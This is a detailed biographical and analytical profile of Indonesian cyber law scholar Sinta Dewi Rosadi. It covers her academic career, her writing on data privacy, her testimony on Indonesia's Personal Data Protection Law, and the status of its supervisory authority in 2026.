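# Sinta Dewi Rosadi: Indonesian scholar of cyber law and data privacy

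## Who is Sinta Dewi Rosadi, and what position does she hold?

Sinta Dewi Rosadi is an Indonesian legal scholar who works on cyber law, especially personal data privacy. She is a professor in the Faculty of Law at Universitas Padjadjaran (Unpad), a state university in Bandung, West Java. In August 2025 she also headed the faculty's department for information technology and intellectual property law. The university gives her name as Sinta Dewi, but most of her publications use Sinta Dewi Rosadi.

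Outside Unpad, she is known mostly through Indonesian legislation and her books. According to an undated profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, she worked on the drafting of several information laws. Indonesia had no general statute on personal data until 2022, and one of her books on privacy, published in 2023, deals with that statute. Rembulan (2025) lists the book in the references of *Pertanggungjawaban Perdata atas Potensi Kebocoran Data Pribadi Mahasiswa dalam Sistem Informasi Terintegrasi*, a law thesis at Universitas Gadjah Mada on civil liability for leaks from that university's student information system.

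### The legal terms, and how Indonesian rules rank

Cyber law is the law of the internet, electronic transactions and digital data. In a textbook, Ahmad M. Ramli, Rosadi's senior colleague at Unpad, defines it more broadly as all the principles, norms, institutions and processes that govern activity conducted through information technology. His definition covers online contracts, hacking and the licensing of telecommunications firms. Indonesian lawyers also call the field *hukum telematika*, from "telecommunications" and "informatics".

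Personal data is information about a person who can be identified from it, either alone or combined with other information. A name is personal data, and so is a phone's location history if someone can work out whose phone it is. Indonesia's Law No. 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection (the PDP Law) has a separate category for more sensitive data, including health, biometric, genetic and financial data, criminal records and data about children.

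Data privacy is a person's claim to some control over what others do with information about them. It is narrower than privacy as a whole, which also protects the home, the body and private correspondence. It also differs from data security, because a company can guard its customer records perfectly and still violate its customers' data privacy by using the records for something they never agreed to. Cloud computing raises this problem because users store their files on a provider's remote servers. Rosadi (2016), in *Konsep Perlindungan Hukum atas Privasi dan Data Pribadi Dikaitkan dengan Penggunaan Cloud*, worried about misuse by both the provider and third parties, and treated such misuse as a violation of human rights.

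Much of the Indonesian argument about privacy depends on how legal rules rank, which Law No. 12 of 2011 sets out. The 1945 Constitution ranks highest, followed by the decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly and then statutes (*undang-undang*), which the House of Representatives and the president must both approve. Next are government regulations (*peraturan pemerintah*), which the president issues to put a statute into effect, and then presidential regulations. Ministerial regulations (*peraturan menteri*) have no fixed place in the ranking and bind people only where a higher rule calls for them or where the minister acts within existing powers. A circular (*surat edaran*), a letter of instruction or guidance from an office-holder, is weaker still. Lawyers class it as soft law, meaning that it states what the authorities expect but carries no legal penalty.

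A rule's rank matters because the Supreme Court can strike down a lower rule that contradicts a higher one, and because only a statute can create a crime at the national level. Before the PDP Law, the most detailed Indonesian rules on personal data were in a 2016 ministerial regulation. Its sanctions ranged from a spoken warning to a temporary halt of the offender's activities and a public notice on a website. A minister could not have made selling a customer list punishable by prison.

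### Degrees

Rosadi's name with full titles is Prof. Dr. Hj. Sinta Dewi, S.H., LL.M. S.H. stands for *sarjana hukum*, the Indonesian first degree in law. LL.M. stands for Master of Laws, the usual name for a postgraduate law degree at English-speaking universities, and Dr. marks a doctorate. Hj. is an honorific for a woman who has made the pilgrimage to Mecca.

Rosadi's academic titles fit a master's degree from abroad and a doctorate from Indonesia, though this is a guess. She has an LL.M., while most lecturers in the faculty's undergraduate guidebook (Universitas Padjadjaran, 2022) have an M.H. (*magister hukum*), the ordinary Indonesian master's degree in law. Several of the lecturers with an LL.M. also have a Ph.D., which usually indicates a doctorate from abroad, but Rosadi puts "Dr." before her name, as most holders of Indonesian doctorates do. However, Indonesian universities have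 also awarded the LL.M., and a person with a foreign doctorate may well prefer "Dr."

Neither Rosadi's profile on The Conversation nor the International Institute of Communications' *Sinta Dewi Rosadi (Dr)*, an undated biography from a policy forum for the communications industry, covers her studies. The universities, the dates and the subject of her dissertation are all missing. Her faculty does publish such histories for some of its staff. Universitas Padjadjaran's *Dr. Tasya Safiranita S.H., M.H*, the profile of a younger colleague, lists the university and years for each of three degrees.

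### Teaching and the Cyber Law Centre

The earliest known date in her career is March 1991, when she entered the Indonesian civil service. The date comes from the employee number beside her name in the guidebook, since Indonesian civil service numbers include the year and month of hiring. She may have started at Unpad later, because civil servants can transfer between institutions.

By 2022 she was teaching eight courses. Four were in cyber law, with a general course on information and communication technology law and courses on privacy in electronic media, telecommunications and digital media, and electronic commerce. The other four were arbitration and alternative dispute resolution, international economic law, international contract law, and a practical class in drafting international contracts. The International Institute of Communications likewise describes her as a specialist in both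 international and technology law. Universitas Padjadjaran lists at least five colleagues who also taught the privacy course, including Ramli and Safiranita.

At some point she chaired the faculty's Cyber Law Centre. The only evidence for this is a biography from the International Institute of Communications, which gives no years for the post. The biography mentions a "Data Protection Bill", so it probably predates October 2022, when the bill became law. The institute also credits her with joint research on data privacy with Privacy International, a British campaign group; the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab; and a data security research centre at the Chinese company Alibaba. It credits her with membership of a United Nations advisory group on privacy as well.

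### When did she become a professor?

The sources give her four different academic titles, and not in an order that makes sense as a career.

| Date | Where the title appears | Title |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Byline of Rosadi's article on cloud computing | Professor |
| Undated | International Institute of Communications, heading | Assistant Professor |
| Undated | International Institute of Communications, main text | Associate Professor |
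| Undated | The Conversation | Professor |
| August 2022 | Universitas Padjadjaran, undergraduate guidebook | Dr. |

Part of the confusion over her title comes from translation. Indonesian lecturers rise through four ranks: *asisten ahli*, *lektor*, *lektor kepala* and *guru besar*. Universities commonly translate *lektor* as assistant professor and *lektor kepala* as associate professor, and only a *guru besar* may use "Prof." in Indonesian. In English, people often call any university teacher a professor, and the 2016 byline, "Professor of Information Technology Law/Data Privacy Law", looks like an example. The heading of the institute's biography has the same phrase, including the slash, with "Assistant" in front. Both probably come from one English self-description that different editors shortened differently. The institute's second title may be there because someone updated the text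 after a promotion but not the heading.

The guidebook is more reliable than any of these because the university knows its own lecturers' ranks and lists them separately. Thirteen lecturers with the title "Prof." come first, and Rosadi is number 25, among the doctors.

She was a professor by 19 August 2025, when her colleague Muhamad Amirulloh gave the public lecture with which Unpad marks a new professorship. In the printed text, *Penguatan Pelindungan Kekayaan Intelektual bagi Pertumbuhan Ekonomi Indonesia di Era Transformasi Digital* (Amirulloh, 2025), he thanks "Prof. Dr. Hj. Sinta Dewi", as head of department, for her help with the administrative side of his promotion. Her own promotion therefore most likely fell between August 2022 and August 2025, though she may have become a professor a little before the guidebook came out, since staff lists often lag behind the date on a preface.

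### Her position in late 2026

Sinta Dewi Rosadi's current title is "Professor". Universitas Padjadjaran's *Center for Cyber Law and Digital Transformation Studies*, a faculty web page, lists "Prof. Dr. Sinta Dewi, S.H., LL.M." as one of the centre's ten members. The page is undated but probably from 2025 or later, because it also lists Amirulloh as "Prof. Dr." He was still "Dr." in the 2022 guidebook and gave his inaugural lecture in August 2025, though such lectures can follow the appointment by some months.

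This centre appears to be the successor to the Cyber Law Centre that Rosadi once chaired, although the faculty does not state the connection. Tasya Safiranita now runs it in place of Rosadi, according to the centre's page and Safiranita's own profile, but neither gives the date of the handover.

Rosadi's post as head of department is separate, and the evidence for it is older. Amirulloh thanked her as head in August 2025, but heads of department serve limited terms, so someone else may have taken over by December 2026. The department was called the Department of Information and Communication Technology Law in the earlier guidebook, but by 2025 its name also included intellectual property, Amirulloh's subject.

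The centre's stated aims are to carry out research, education, advocacy and outreach on cyber law and to improve public understanding of the subject. Its members hold seminars, workshops and training sessions. The centre also sets out a course of study for undergraduates, who must first take cyber law and intellectual property law. Students who specialise then take telecommunications, copyright and electronic commerce in one semester, and privacy, trademarks and a case-study course on cybercrime and intellectual property in the other. All four cyber law courses that Rosadi taught in 2022 have a counterpart in this programme.

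### Her name in catalogues and indexes

Rosadi's name makes her work harder to look up. Many Indonesians have no family name, so software that requires one may file them under any part of their name. Rosadi can appear as "Sinta Dewi", "Sinta Dewi Rosadi", "Rosadi, Sinta Dewi" or "Dewi Rosadi, Sinta". Garuda, the Indonesian government's index of academic journals, lists several of these as separate authors.

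One of the index's records lists her at Parahyangan Catholic University, a private university also in Bandung. The record's only item is Dewi Rosadi and Gumelar Pratama (2018), *Urgensi Perlindungan Data Privasi dalam Era Ekonomi Digital di Indonesia*, an article on data privacy in the digital economy. Parahyangan's law faculty publishes the journal, and the index seems to have listed the publisher as her employer. Her co-author's affiliation also points to a mistake, since Garry Gumelar Pratama is a lecturer in Rosadi's own faculty at Unpad.

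The same check connects two more records to her. The second record, under "Sinta Dewi Rosadi", lists only Kusumawardani, Rosadi and Gultom (2020), *Good Corporate Governance Principles on Internet Intermediary Companies in Protecting the Privacy*. The third, under "Sinta Dewi", lists only Salsabila, Dewi and Wulandari (2023), *Tindakan Doxing Di Media Sosial Berdasarkan Undang-Undang Nomor 19 Tahun 2016*, on doxing, the hostile publication of someone's private details. Elisatris Gultom teaches company law at Unpad and Widati Wulandari teaches criminal law there, so both articles belong to the same Rosadi. A reader who relied on any one of the three records would credit her with only one publication.

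A fourth record, under "Dewi, Sinta" in Garuda, has the opposite problem, as it almost certainly combines the work of several people. It covers journals of linguistics, public health, architecture and agricultural technology, and includes a 2024 paper on learning to speak English by a different Sinta Dewi. It also includes *Qiyas*, the law journal that published the doxing article, so some of Rosadi's work is probably listed there too.

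## What has she argued about privacy in the digital economy?

Most of Rosadi's writing on privacy supports her argument that Indonesia needs a single personal data statute covering both government and business, and a supervisory body to enforce it. She called for a statute as early as 2009, thirteen years before the PDP Law. Her articles differ mainly in the industry they examine and in how much they leave to companies' own rules.

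### The books

In her 2016 article on cloud computing, Rosadi cites *Cyberlaw: Perlindungan Privasi atas Informasi Pribadi dalam E-Commerce Menurut Hukum Internasional* (2009; "Cyberlaw: Protecting the Privacy of Personal Information in E-Commerce under International Law") for the idea that markets can sometimes regulate online behaviour without legislation. She also cites it for the claim that Indonesia needs a statute covering ordinary as well as electronic records. A second book from 2009 covers how different states regulate privacy in e-commerce.

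*Cyber Law: Aspek Data Privasi Menurut Hukum Internasional, Regional, dan Nasional* (2015), or "Cyber Law: Aspects of Data Privacy under International, Regional and National Law", is broader, covering data privacy in general and comparing the three levels of law in its title. It was still in use a decade later, when Hakim (2025) listed it beside Rosadi's 2023 commentary on the PDP Law in *Pelindungan Hukum Data Pribadi Pengguna Layanan Jasa Berbasis AI*, a Universitas Gadjah Mada thesis on AI services.

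Her articles use the same three levels. Her international sources include the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects privacy, family, home and correspondence. Her regional sources are EU law and the 2004 privacy framework of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), to which Indonesia belongs.

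For national law she relies on Article 28G of the Indonesian Constitution. The article promises protection of a person's self, family, honour, dignity and property, but it does not mention privacy, so a lawyer has to read privacy into it. Rosadi and Pratama (2018), in *Perlindungan Privasi dan Data Pribadi dalam Era Ekonomi Digital di Indonesia*, do this with the help of an 1890 essay by two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who argued for a legal right to privacy. (This is almost certainly the article that Garuda lists under a title beginning with *Urgensi*.)

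### The rules before the PDP Law

Indonesia already had privacy rules when Rosadi called for a statute, but they were scattered across many laws. Rosadi and Pratama reviewed them sector by sector. The Health Law protected patients' secrets, the Telecommunications Law banned wiretapping, and the Population Administration Law entitled residents to compensation if officials misused their data. The Banking Law required banks to keep information about depositors and their deposits secret, with six exceptions, including tax inquiries and criminal cases. This requirement did not cover people who only borrowed from a bank, for example on a credit card.

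The closest thing to a general rule was Article 26 of Indonesia's Law No. 11 of 2008 on Electronic Information and Transactions (the ITE Law). Under the article, anyone who uses a person's data through electronic media needs that person's consent, unless another law provides otherwise. Anyone whose data is used without consent can sue for damages. The article's official explanation describes three rights: to enjoy a private life free from interference, to communicate without surveillance, and to control access to information about oneself.

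Ministerial Regulation No. 20 of 2016 on personal data in electronic systems added more detail, but it carries only mild sanctions. In *The Effectiveness of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Regulation Number 20 of 2016*, Shiddiq, Rosadi and Permata (2019) applied the regulation to SIM card registration, which required customers to give phone companies their identity data. They found that it covered most of the basic protections but not the third parties that inevitably become involved. The regulation is still in force, and Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists it among the rules that apply alongside the PDP Law.

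### Credit cards: rules that did not stop the trade

In *Prinsip-Prinsip Perlindungan Data Pribadi Nasabah Kartu Kredit Menurut Ketentuan Nasional dan Implementasinya* ("Principles of Personal Data Protection for Credit Card Customers under National Provisions, and Their Implementation"), Rosadi (2017) asked whether the existing rules on credit card customers' data followed accepted data protection principles and how those rules worked in practice.

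Banks had a strong motive to trade customer data. The number of credit cards in Indonesia grew from about 300,000 in 1990 to 17.66 million in September 2017, and high interest rates made each new cardholder valuable. According to Rosadi, card centres swapped customers' details, and banks sold them to each other directly or through data brokers. The outside sales agencies that banks hired also traded the data and used it to fill in card applications. Some people received a completed application form in the post, sometimes with the card enclosed.

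The consent rule in Article 26 of the ITE Law should have prevented this, as should a much more specific 2005 regulation from the central bank, Bank Indonesia. The regulation required a bank to explain the purpose and consequences and obtain written consent before giving a customer's details to anyone outside the bank for commercial purposes. The protected details included the customer's address, date of birth, telephone number and mother's name. A bank could not treat an unsigned request as consent. To use another company's list for marketing, it needed a written statement from that company.

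Rosadi found that banks' standard contracts undermined the consent rule. A clause in the application authorised the bank to use the customer's data for its own and other purposes, and the customer could not refuse it. The regulation stopped banks from treating silence as consent, but a customer who signed the application had not stayed silent. Separately, Bank Indonesia acknowledged that it had no power to stop the sales agencies, because they were not banks.

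She argues that the ITE Law fell short because it protected only data accessed electronically and its wording was too general. She considers the central bank's regulation fairly good in content but too narrow in scope, since many of the offenders were agencies outside the banking system. A statute that bound everyone who handled personal data would close the gaps in both. She calls for one only in the acknowledgements, where she hopes her research will encourage the government to draft it soon.

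The second reason is stronger because it follows directly from who the central bank can regulate. But Rosadi does not address the obvious objection that Ministerial Regulation 20 of 2016, then about a year old, applied to operators of electronic systems in every sector, including sales agencies that kept their lists on computers. Her later finding with Shiddiq and Permata, that the regulation did not cover third parties, partly answers this objection.

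She also does not fully answer her first question. She lists nine principles, which she attributes to the APEC framework, but does not check the Indonesian rules against each one. She says the central bank's regulation dealt with consent, purpose and disclosure, but she mentions no provisions on how long a bank may keep data or whether customers can see and correct their records.

### What her method can and cannot show

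Nearly all of this work is normative legal research (*yuridis normatif*), a standard method in Indonesian law faculties. The researcher collects constitutions, statutes, regulations and scholarly writing, works out what they require, and compares them with each other, with general principles or with foreign law.

Reading legal texts is a good way to find gaps in the law. It can establish, for example, that a central bank regulation does not bind a telemarketing agency. But it cannot show how often agencies traded customer lists, how much harm this did, or whether a new statute would reduce that harm. Answering those questions requires interviews, complaint records, a sample of contracts, or a comparison of conditions before and after a change in the law.

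In the credit card article, Rosadi's evidence about actual practice comes largely from news reports and comments by Bank Indonesia. She describes the contract clause as common but does not say how many contracts she examined. Her cloud computing article mentions fieldwork as well as library research but reports no interviews or observations. Her conclusions about the law are therefore much better supported than those about what banks and technology companies did.

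### Which model should Indonesia choose?

A country can protect personal data with separate rules for each sector, as the United States does, or with one comprehensive law, as the EU does. Rosadi (2013), in *Data Privacy*, a paper for a conference of technology lawyers in Bangkok, described both approaches without recommending either. She blamed Indonesia's weak protection on culture and on poor understanding among officials, companies and the public. But she thought awareness had grown in the previous five years, as the government gathered data for electronic identity cards and banks passed on customers' details without consent.

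She was already working on cloud computing by then. Dewi and Jumhur (2013), in *Implikasi Cloud Computing (Komputer Awan) Terhadap Perlindungan Privasi Atas Data Pribadi Pelanggan*, a four-month project that Unpad funded, asked how Indonesia should protect customers whose data a cloud provider might disclose to others. (The report gives Rosadi's rank as *lektor kepala*, so she was an associate professor by November 2013.)

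In her 2016 article, she argues that cloud customers lose control of their files. The provider's computers are often in another country, frequently the United States, where companies largely set their own privacy rules, so an Indonesian customer with a complaint faces a foreign jurisdiction and a different law. As a warning, she cites terms under which Amazon's cloud service could close accounts and delete content at its own discretion, and a Google policy that, in her reading, let the company distribute personal data without asking permission.

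She proposes a "hybrid" of law and market. The law would set the principles and penalties. The industry would manage its own risks and publish privacy policies that tell customers how it will use their data, so that they can choose a provider they trust. She calls this "privacy by design", although the term usually means building privacy protection into the technology itself.

Rosadi herself raises the main objection to the market half of this plan. In the United States and Singapore, she writes, self-regulation was hard to make effective because no institution specifically supervised the providers. She replies that it could work in Indonesia if a supervisory body applied fair information principles and could punish violations. Her reply is reasonable, but it means that protection would come mostly from the law, through a regulator that can penalise companies for bad policies. Publishing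 a policy does not protect anyone by itself, since her own complaint about Google concerned a published privacy policy.

Rosadi (2018) developed the hybrid approach further in *Protecting Privacy On Personal Data In Digital Economic Era*. She argued that a comprehensive law gives certainty, binds the state as well as companies, and suits a civil law country such as Indonesia, where legislation is a main source of law. She wanted the law to cover paper and electronic records, with exceptions for national security, defence, the public interest and court proceedings. She added privacy-enhancing technology to legislation and the market, along with codes of conduct that would bind multinational companies and all their affiliates.

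The supervisor she described would be independent, even though the government would appoint and finance it. It would issue guidance, investigate complaints, oversee industry codes and mediate disputes, and people could go to court if mediation failed. She called this arrangement between state and industry "co-regulatory", which describes it better than "market-based".

Another objection is that privacy is a Western idea with little basis in Indonesian life. Rosadi partly agrees, writing that most Asians traditionally lived in communal societies that paid little attention to data privacy. But she argues that information technology has made privacy more important everywhere, and that Indonesia has accepted privacy as a human right, for instance by ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. She also argues that Indonesia should meet European standards because it wants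 to trade with Europe.

Arsjad, Rosadi and Permata (2020), in *Pengaturan dan Tanggung Jawab Penyedia Jasa Layanan Komputasi Awan*, found that Indonesia's ITE Law and a 2019 government regulation covered cloud services implicitly. The 2019 regulation allowed operators to store data inside or outside Indonesia under the ministry's supervision, but there were still no rules specifically for the cloud.

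### Does privacy law help the digital economy?

Rosadi and Garry Gumelar Pratama made an economic case for the statute. They argue that people will not buy online if they fear for their data, so the digital economy depends on "online trust". In the past, people could protect their papers by locking them in a drawer or a safe, and scattered laws were good enough. Online shoppers, however, have to give their data to companies that can easily pass it on, and they do not know where it is physically stored. Rosadi and Pratama conclude that the state has to step in because people can no longer protect their data themselves.

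They call the solution "convergence", meaning that the scattered rules should be brought together in one statute. In their view, the statute should meet three criteria. It should have an international character, for example by allowing data transfers abroad only with special consent and only to countries with equivalent protection. It should treat privacy as a positive right, which obliges the state to act as well as to refrain from interfering. And it should connect individuals to the economic community, because people who feel protected are more willing to take part. This differs from the usual view of privacy as a barrier between a person and society.

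The economic claim is the weak point of the argument. Rosadi and Pratama describe a straight-line relationship between threats to privacy and economic growth, and warn that Indonesia's digital economy will stagnate or even shrink as trust falls. Their evidence for low trust is a 2013 news report. In her other 2018 article, Rosadi called the digital economy's potential huge and rapidly increasing, and cited a forecast that it would contribute nearly 100 billion US dollars a year by 2025. Fast growth without a privacy statute means that any effect of low trust was not strong enough to stop growth. It does not prove them wrong, because the economy might have grown even faster with a statute, and the size of that effect cannot be measured from legal texts. The human rights argument for a statute does not depend on the economic claim.

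Rosadi also had a stake in the bill she and Pratama supported, because Unpad's Cyber Law Centre had worked with the communications ministry on the academic study for it. She examined a later version in a 2023 article with three co-authors.

Rosadi and Tahira (2018), in *Consumer Protection in Digital Economy Era*, apply the trust argument to shoppers. They write that e-commerce is impersonal, which weakens the relationship between buyer and seller and leaves consumers more vulnerable to unfair practices. They want both government and business to protect consumers' trust.

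The convergence that Rosadi and Pratama wanted is still incomplete. According to Chambers, sectoral rules continue to supplement the PDP Law as long as they do not conflict with it. In finance, these include consumer protection regulations that Bank Indonesia and the Financial Services Authority issued in 2023.

### Doxing and the right to be forgotten

Consent rules are of little use once private information is online, a problem Rosadi addresses in later joint work. The right to be forgotten lets a person, under certain conditions, have information about them deleted or removed from search results. It became widely known in 2014, when the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to remove some links to outdated information about a Spanish man. *The Right to be Forgotten* (Zeller, Trakman, Walters and Rosadi, 2019) compares the EU's experience with that of Australia, Indonesia, Japan and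 Singapore.

Indonesia added its own version of the right to be forgotten to Article 26 of the ITE Law in 2016. The operator of an electronic system must delete irrelevant information at the request of the person concerned, but only if a court orders it.

In *The Urgency of Doxing on Social Media Regulation*, Yudiana, Rosadi and Priowirjanto (2022) asked how Indonesia should regulate doxing, in comparison with other countries, and how the right to be forgotten could help victims. They concluded that Indonesia needed a specific rule on doxing, and that it should reformulate the right to be forgotten and use it against doxing content.

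A fine or prison sentence punishes the person who posted a home address, but the address stays online until someone removes it. The existing deletion rule covers "irrelevant" information, so it is poorly suited to a victim's current address, which is harmful because it is accurate and up to date. A court order also takes time, and other users can copy a post within minutes.

A year later, Salsabila, Dewi and Wulandari found that several parts of the ITE Law already applied to doxing: Article 26 on consent, three paragraphs of Article 27 on prohibited content, and Article 30 on how the doxer obtained the data. This seems at first to contradict the call for a special rule. Crime victims who dox the offender to seek justice may also face a lawsuit, criminal penalties or the administrative sanctions in Ministerial Regulation 20.

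The two findings are compatible. The three paragraphs of Article 27 dealt with indecency, defamation and extortion or threats, and publishing someone's accurate home address may involve none of these. Unless the person who posted it had broken into a computer system to get it, the victim's main options were a civil claim or an administrative complaint. The PDP Law, which Indonesia passed later in 2022, narrowed this gap by making it a crime to disclose another person's data unlawfully.

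A faster right to deletion could let politicians or convicted criminals remove accurate news reports about themselves. Requiring a court order slows down doxing victims, but it also guards against this misuse. A reformed rule could avoid the problem by treating home addresses and identity numbers differently from journalism.

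## What part has she played in making Indonesian data protection law?

Rosadi helped start the bill that became the PDP Law and advised the House of Representatives on it in 2020. The evidence comes mainly from DPR RI (2024), the House's official transcript of a hearing on 1 July 2020, where Rosadi testified and another expert described her earlier role. Her part in other laws is harder to establish, and for two of them the only evidence is her own undated profiles.

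### Adviser or drafter?

The International Institute of Communications calls her a "resource person" on several bills. This is the usual translation of *narasumber*, an expert whom officials invite to explain a subject or comment on a text, and who may not help write the bill. According to The Conversation, she also worked on the drafting.

| Law or bill | Evidence beyond the profiles |
|---|---|
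| ITE Law (2008) | Her own testimony in DPR RI |
| Freedom of information law (2008) | None |
| Telecommunications or "convergence" bill | None |
| PDP Law (2022) | Her testimony and a colleague's in DPR RI; her centre's work on the academic study |

The two profiles probably mean the same telecommunications bill, a plan to bring telecommunications, broadcasting and the internet under one law. It never passed.

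Rosadi told the House that "we" academics began drafting the ITE bill in 2000 and proposed Article 26, the consent rule for personal data. She said data protection got only one article because the government had little interest in it at the time. She thought the article was too short but still valuable, because two later government regulations on electronic systems based their data protection rules on it. This is her own account, but she gave it in front of other specialists in the field.

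Edmon Makarim, a technology lawyer at the University of Indonesia, also described her part in the PDP Law at the same hearing. He said that the bill dated from 2008 to 2010, and that a legal adviser at the ministry for administrative reform had the idea and "Bu Sinta" (Ms Sinta) helped. The plan failed there and moved to the communications ministry, where it passed from one directorate to another. Makarim recalled urging her to follow the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which was then unfinished. She answered that it was still a long way off. The EU adopted it in 2016, six years before Indonesia passed its own law.

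According to Rosadi, the communications ministry's work began in 2012 with the *naskah akademik*, the academic study that sets out the reasons for an Indonesian bill. The Jakarta Post's *Navigating the murky waters of data protection law* (2022) dates the initial assessment of the bill to 2014. The two dates may refer to different stages. Since Unpad's Cyber Law Centre worked on the study, Rosadi probably drafted mainly for the study rather than the final wording of the articles.

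### Her testimony to the House

The government submitted the bill on 24 January 2020, with 72 articles in 15 chapters, according to Conventus Law (2020). It went to Commission I, the House committee that handles communications. Ministers explained the bill to the commission on 25 February, and the commission heard experts, campaign groups and industry associations in July (DPR RI 2020, the record of a later meeting). Rosadi was one of five experts the commission heard on 1 July, and she spoke about *politik hukum*, the policy aims behind a law.

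She spent much of her time on whether Indonesia needed the law at all. She said it was too late to object that privacy was a Western idea. She cited the Australian privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf's view that privacy was not well rooted in Asian societies, but she blamed this on weak institutions and said privacy had long been known in Bali and in every religion. This goes further than her articles, in which she partly accepted that privacy was a Western idea.

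She also argued that Indonesia, as a welfare state, should not follow the United States in leaving privacy to individual choice. In her view, Americans might read a privacy policy before clicking, but Indonesians were different and needed the state to step in. She probably overestimated Americans, few of whom regularly read such policies, but that makes the case for legal rules stronger.

Rosadi expected the statute to change how people think, although she said that no law could solve every problem. She gave the ITE Law as an example, because she believed it had made Indonesians more careful about spreading harmful information or defaming others. I doubt the two laws are comparable in this way.

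The ITE Law changed behaviour because the police enforced it against individuals, sometimes for mere criticism. Most duties in a data protection law fall on companies and government offices, and enforcing those duties requires a regulator.

She also made a more practical argument, based on data breaches. She listed recent reports involving the airline Malindo, the online marketplaces Bukalapak and Tokopedia, the election commission and the police, who denied a leak. Data on Covid-19 patients had also reportedly gone on sale, though she noted that neither ministry concerned had confirmed it. She complained that the draft dealt with illegal acts such as selling data but had no articles on breaches. She thought it should have made the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for breaches.

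### The argument over an independent authority

Rizki Aulia Rahman Natakusumah, a member of the commission, told Rosadi that the communications minister wanted an independent supervisory body, but under his own ministry, and asked whether she meant one fully independent of the government. She replied that good practice was a commission outside both government and business, because it would have to supervise both.

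She admitted that some ministries opposed any new commission, so the academic study had also considered giving the job to the existing commission on public information. As foreign examples, she cited the regulators in Singapore and Malaysia, which she said had started under a ministry and later broken away. But Singapore's is part of the state's media and telecommunications regulator, and Malaysia's commissioner answers to a minister.

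Trade with Europe gave Rosadi another reason to want an independent commission. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers equivalent to its own. She explained that it looks at a country's legal principles, whether an independent commission enforces them, and how active the country is in international privacy forums. Japan had needed two years of negotiations between its commission and the EU's, she said, and without a commission Indonesia would have no one to negotiate for it.

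Makarim also asked for an independent commission at the same hearing, and the Jakarta think tank CIPS warned that supervision by a ministry could cause conflicts of interest. The issue later threatened to block the bill. In IndonesiaSatu's *Pemerintah dinilai tak konsisten RUU PDP terancam deadlock*, Abdul Kharis Almasyhari, a leader of Commission I, accused the government of going back on an agreement. He said both sides had wanted a body that answered directly to the president, until the ministry's negotiators proposed one under the ministry.

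The House passed the bill on 20 September 2022, as Deloitte records, and the president signed it on 17 October. The law lets the president set up the authority, makes it answerable to the president, and leaves the details to a presidential regulation.

### The article on the 2020 bill

In a 2023 academic journal article, *Indonesia’s personal data protection bill, 2020*, Rosadi and three co-authors also assessed whether the draft met the needs of the new digital economy. Her co-authors were Andreas Noviandika, Firsta Rahadatul Aisy and Robert Walters, who had also worked with her on the book about the right to be forgotten.

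*Indonesia's personal data protection bill, 2020* starts from growing public distrust of the institutions that manage personal data. It argues that poor management makes cybercrime and a lack of accountability more likely. In 2018 Rosadi and Pratama had worried mainly that distrust would keep people from shopping online. The 2020 article also addresses how institutions behave once they have the data, which a data protection law can change more directly.

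Although the journal issue came out in March 2023, six months after the House passed the bill, the article discusses a draft and not the law in force. Her objections at the hearing concerned the same draft and are useful for judging the final text.

### What the PDP Law requires

Under the PDP Law, people can ask who is using their data and why, get a copy, correct mistakes, withdraw consent and have data deleted. They can also object to certain automated decisions, move their data to another provider and sue for compensation. The law has exceptions, such as for national defence and law enforcement.

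Controllers need a legal basis for everything they do with personal data. There are six, including consent, a contract and a legal duty. Controllers must also keep data secure, record what they do with it and assess high-risk uses in advance. These duties bind public bodies as well as companies, as Rosadi had wanted. She had told the House that a government office may use data for public services but must not pass it to businesses for marketing.

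The final law meets her objection about breaches. Article 46 requires a controller to notify the authority and the people affected in writing within three days of a breach, and Article 47 makes the controller responsible for its processing. Her testimony may have helped bring about these rules, but the GDPR has similar ones and was an obvious model.

The law is looser on transfers abroad than she and Pratama had proposed. They wanted to require both consent and equivalent protection, but Article 56 treats these as alternatives. A company can send data to a country with equal or stronger protection, or rely on binding safeguards such as a contract. If neither is available, the person's consent is enough. This makes trade easier, but it brings back the problem of forced consent that she found in credit card contracts.

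It is harder to judge whether the law provides for an independent authority. An authority under the president is outside the communications ministry but still part of the government it has to supervise. It therefore falls short of the ideal she described in 2020 and is closer to the government-financed supervisor she proposed in 2018.

### Does the authority exist?

The data protection authority did not exist in early November 2026. The two years companies had to adapt to the law ended in October 2024. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (Deradjat, Timur and colleagues, 2025) still reported that a minister intended to set up the authority as soon as possible.

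In July 2026 the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said that the authority would not operate under the ministry, according to *Pemerintah Siapkan Lembaga Independen Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2026). On 4 November the ministry said that the draft presidential regulation had reached its final stage and was with the president. It was also preparing a task force for the period before the authority starts work, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026).

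Indonesia issued the detailed rules before the regulator was in place. *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan* (Untari, 2026) describes Government Regulation No. 33 of 2026, which sets fines of up to 2% of a company's annual revenue. The amount, which can be zero, depends on factors such as the harm done, how long the violation lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated. The authority may also weigh other factors, so the fines will depend a lot on the people who run it.

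Until the regulator exists, victims can still sue and the police can still investigate crimes under the law. Companies must also comply already, as Raditya Kosasih, a board member of Indonesia's association of data protection practitioners, pointed out in October 2026 (Untari, 2026, *APPDI Ingatkan Perusahaan Cermati Aturan Transfer Data ke Eropa*). He also warned companies against copying European contract templates for transfers of Indonesian data, which the PDP Law covers even when it is processed abroad. But by the criteria Rosadi gave the House, the EU is unlikely to recognise Indonesia's protection as equivalent until the country has a working regulator.

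### Her work since the law passed

In 2023, the Jakarta publisher Sinar Grafika released her commentary, *Pembahasan UU Pelindungan Data Pribadi (UU RI No. 27 Tahun 2022)*, or "A Discussion of the Personal Data Protection Law", according to the bibliography in Hakim. At the time, there was no regulator whose decisions she could discuss. The book also predates the 2026 regulation, which has at least 185 articles against the law's 76, so it doesn't cover the current rules on fines, for example.

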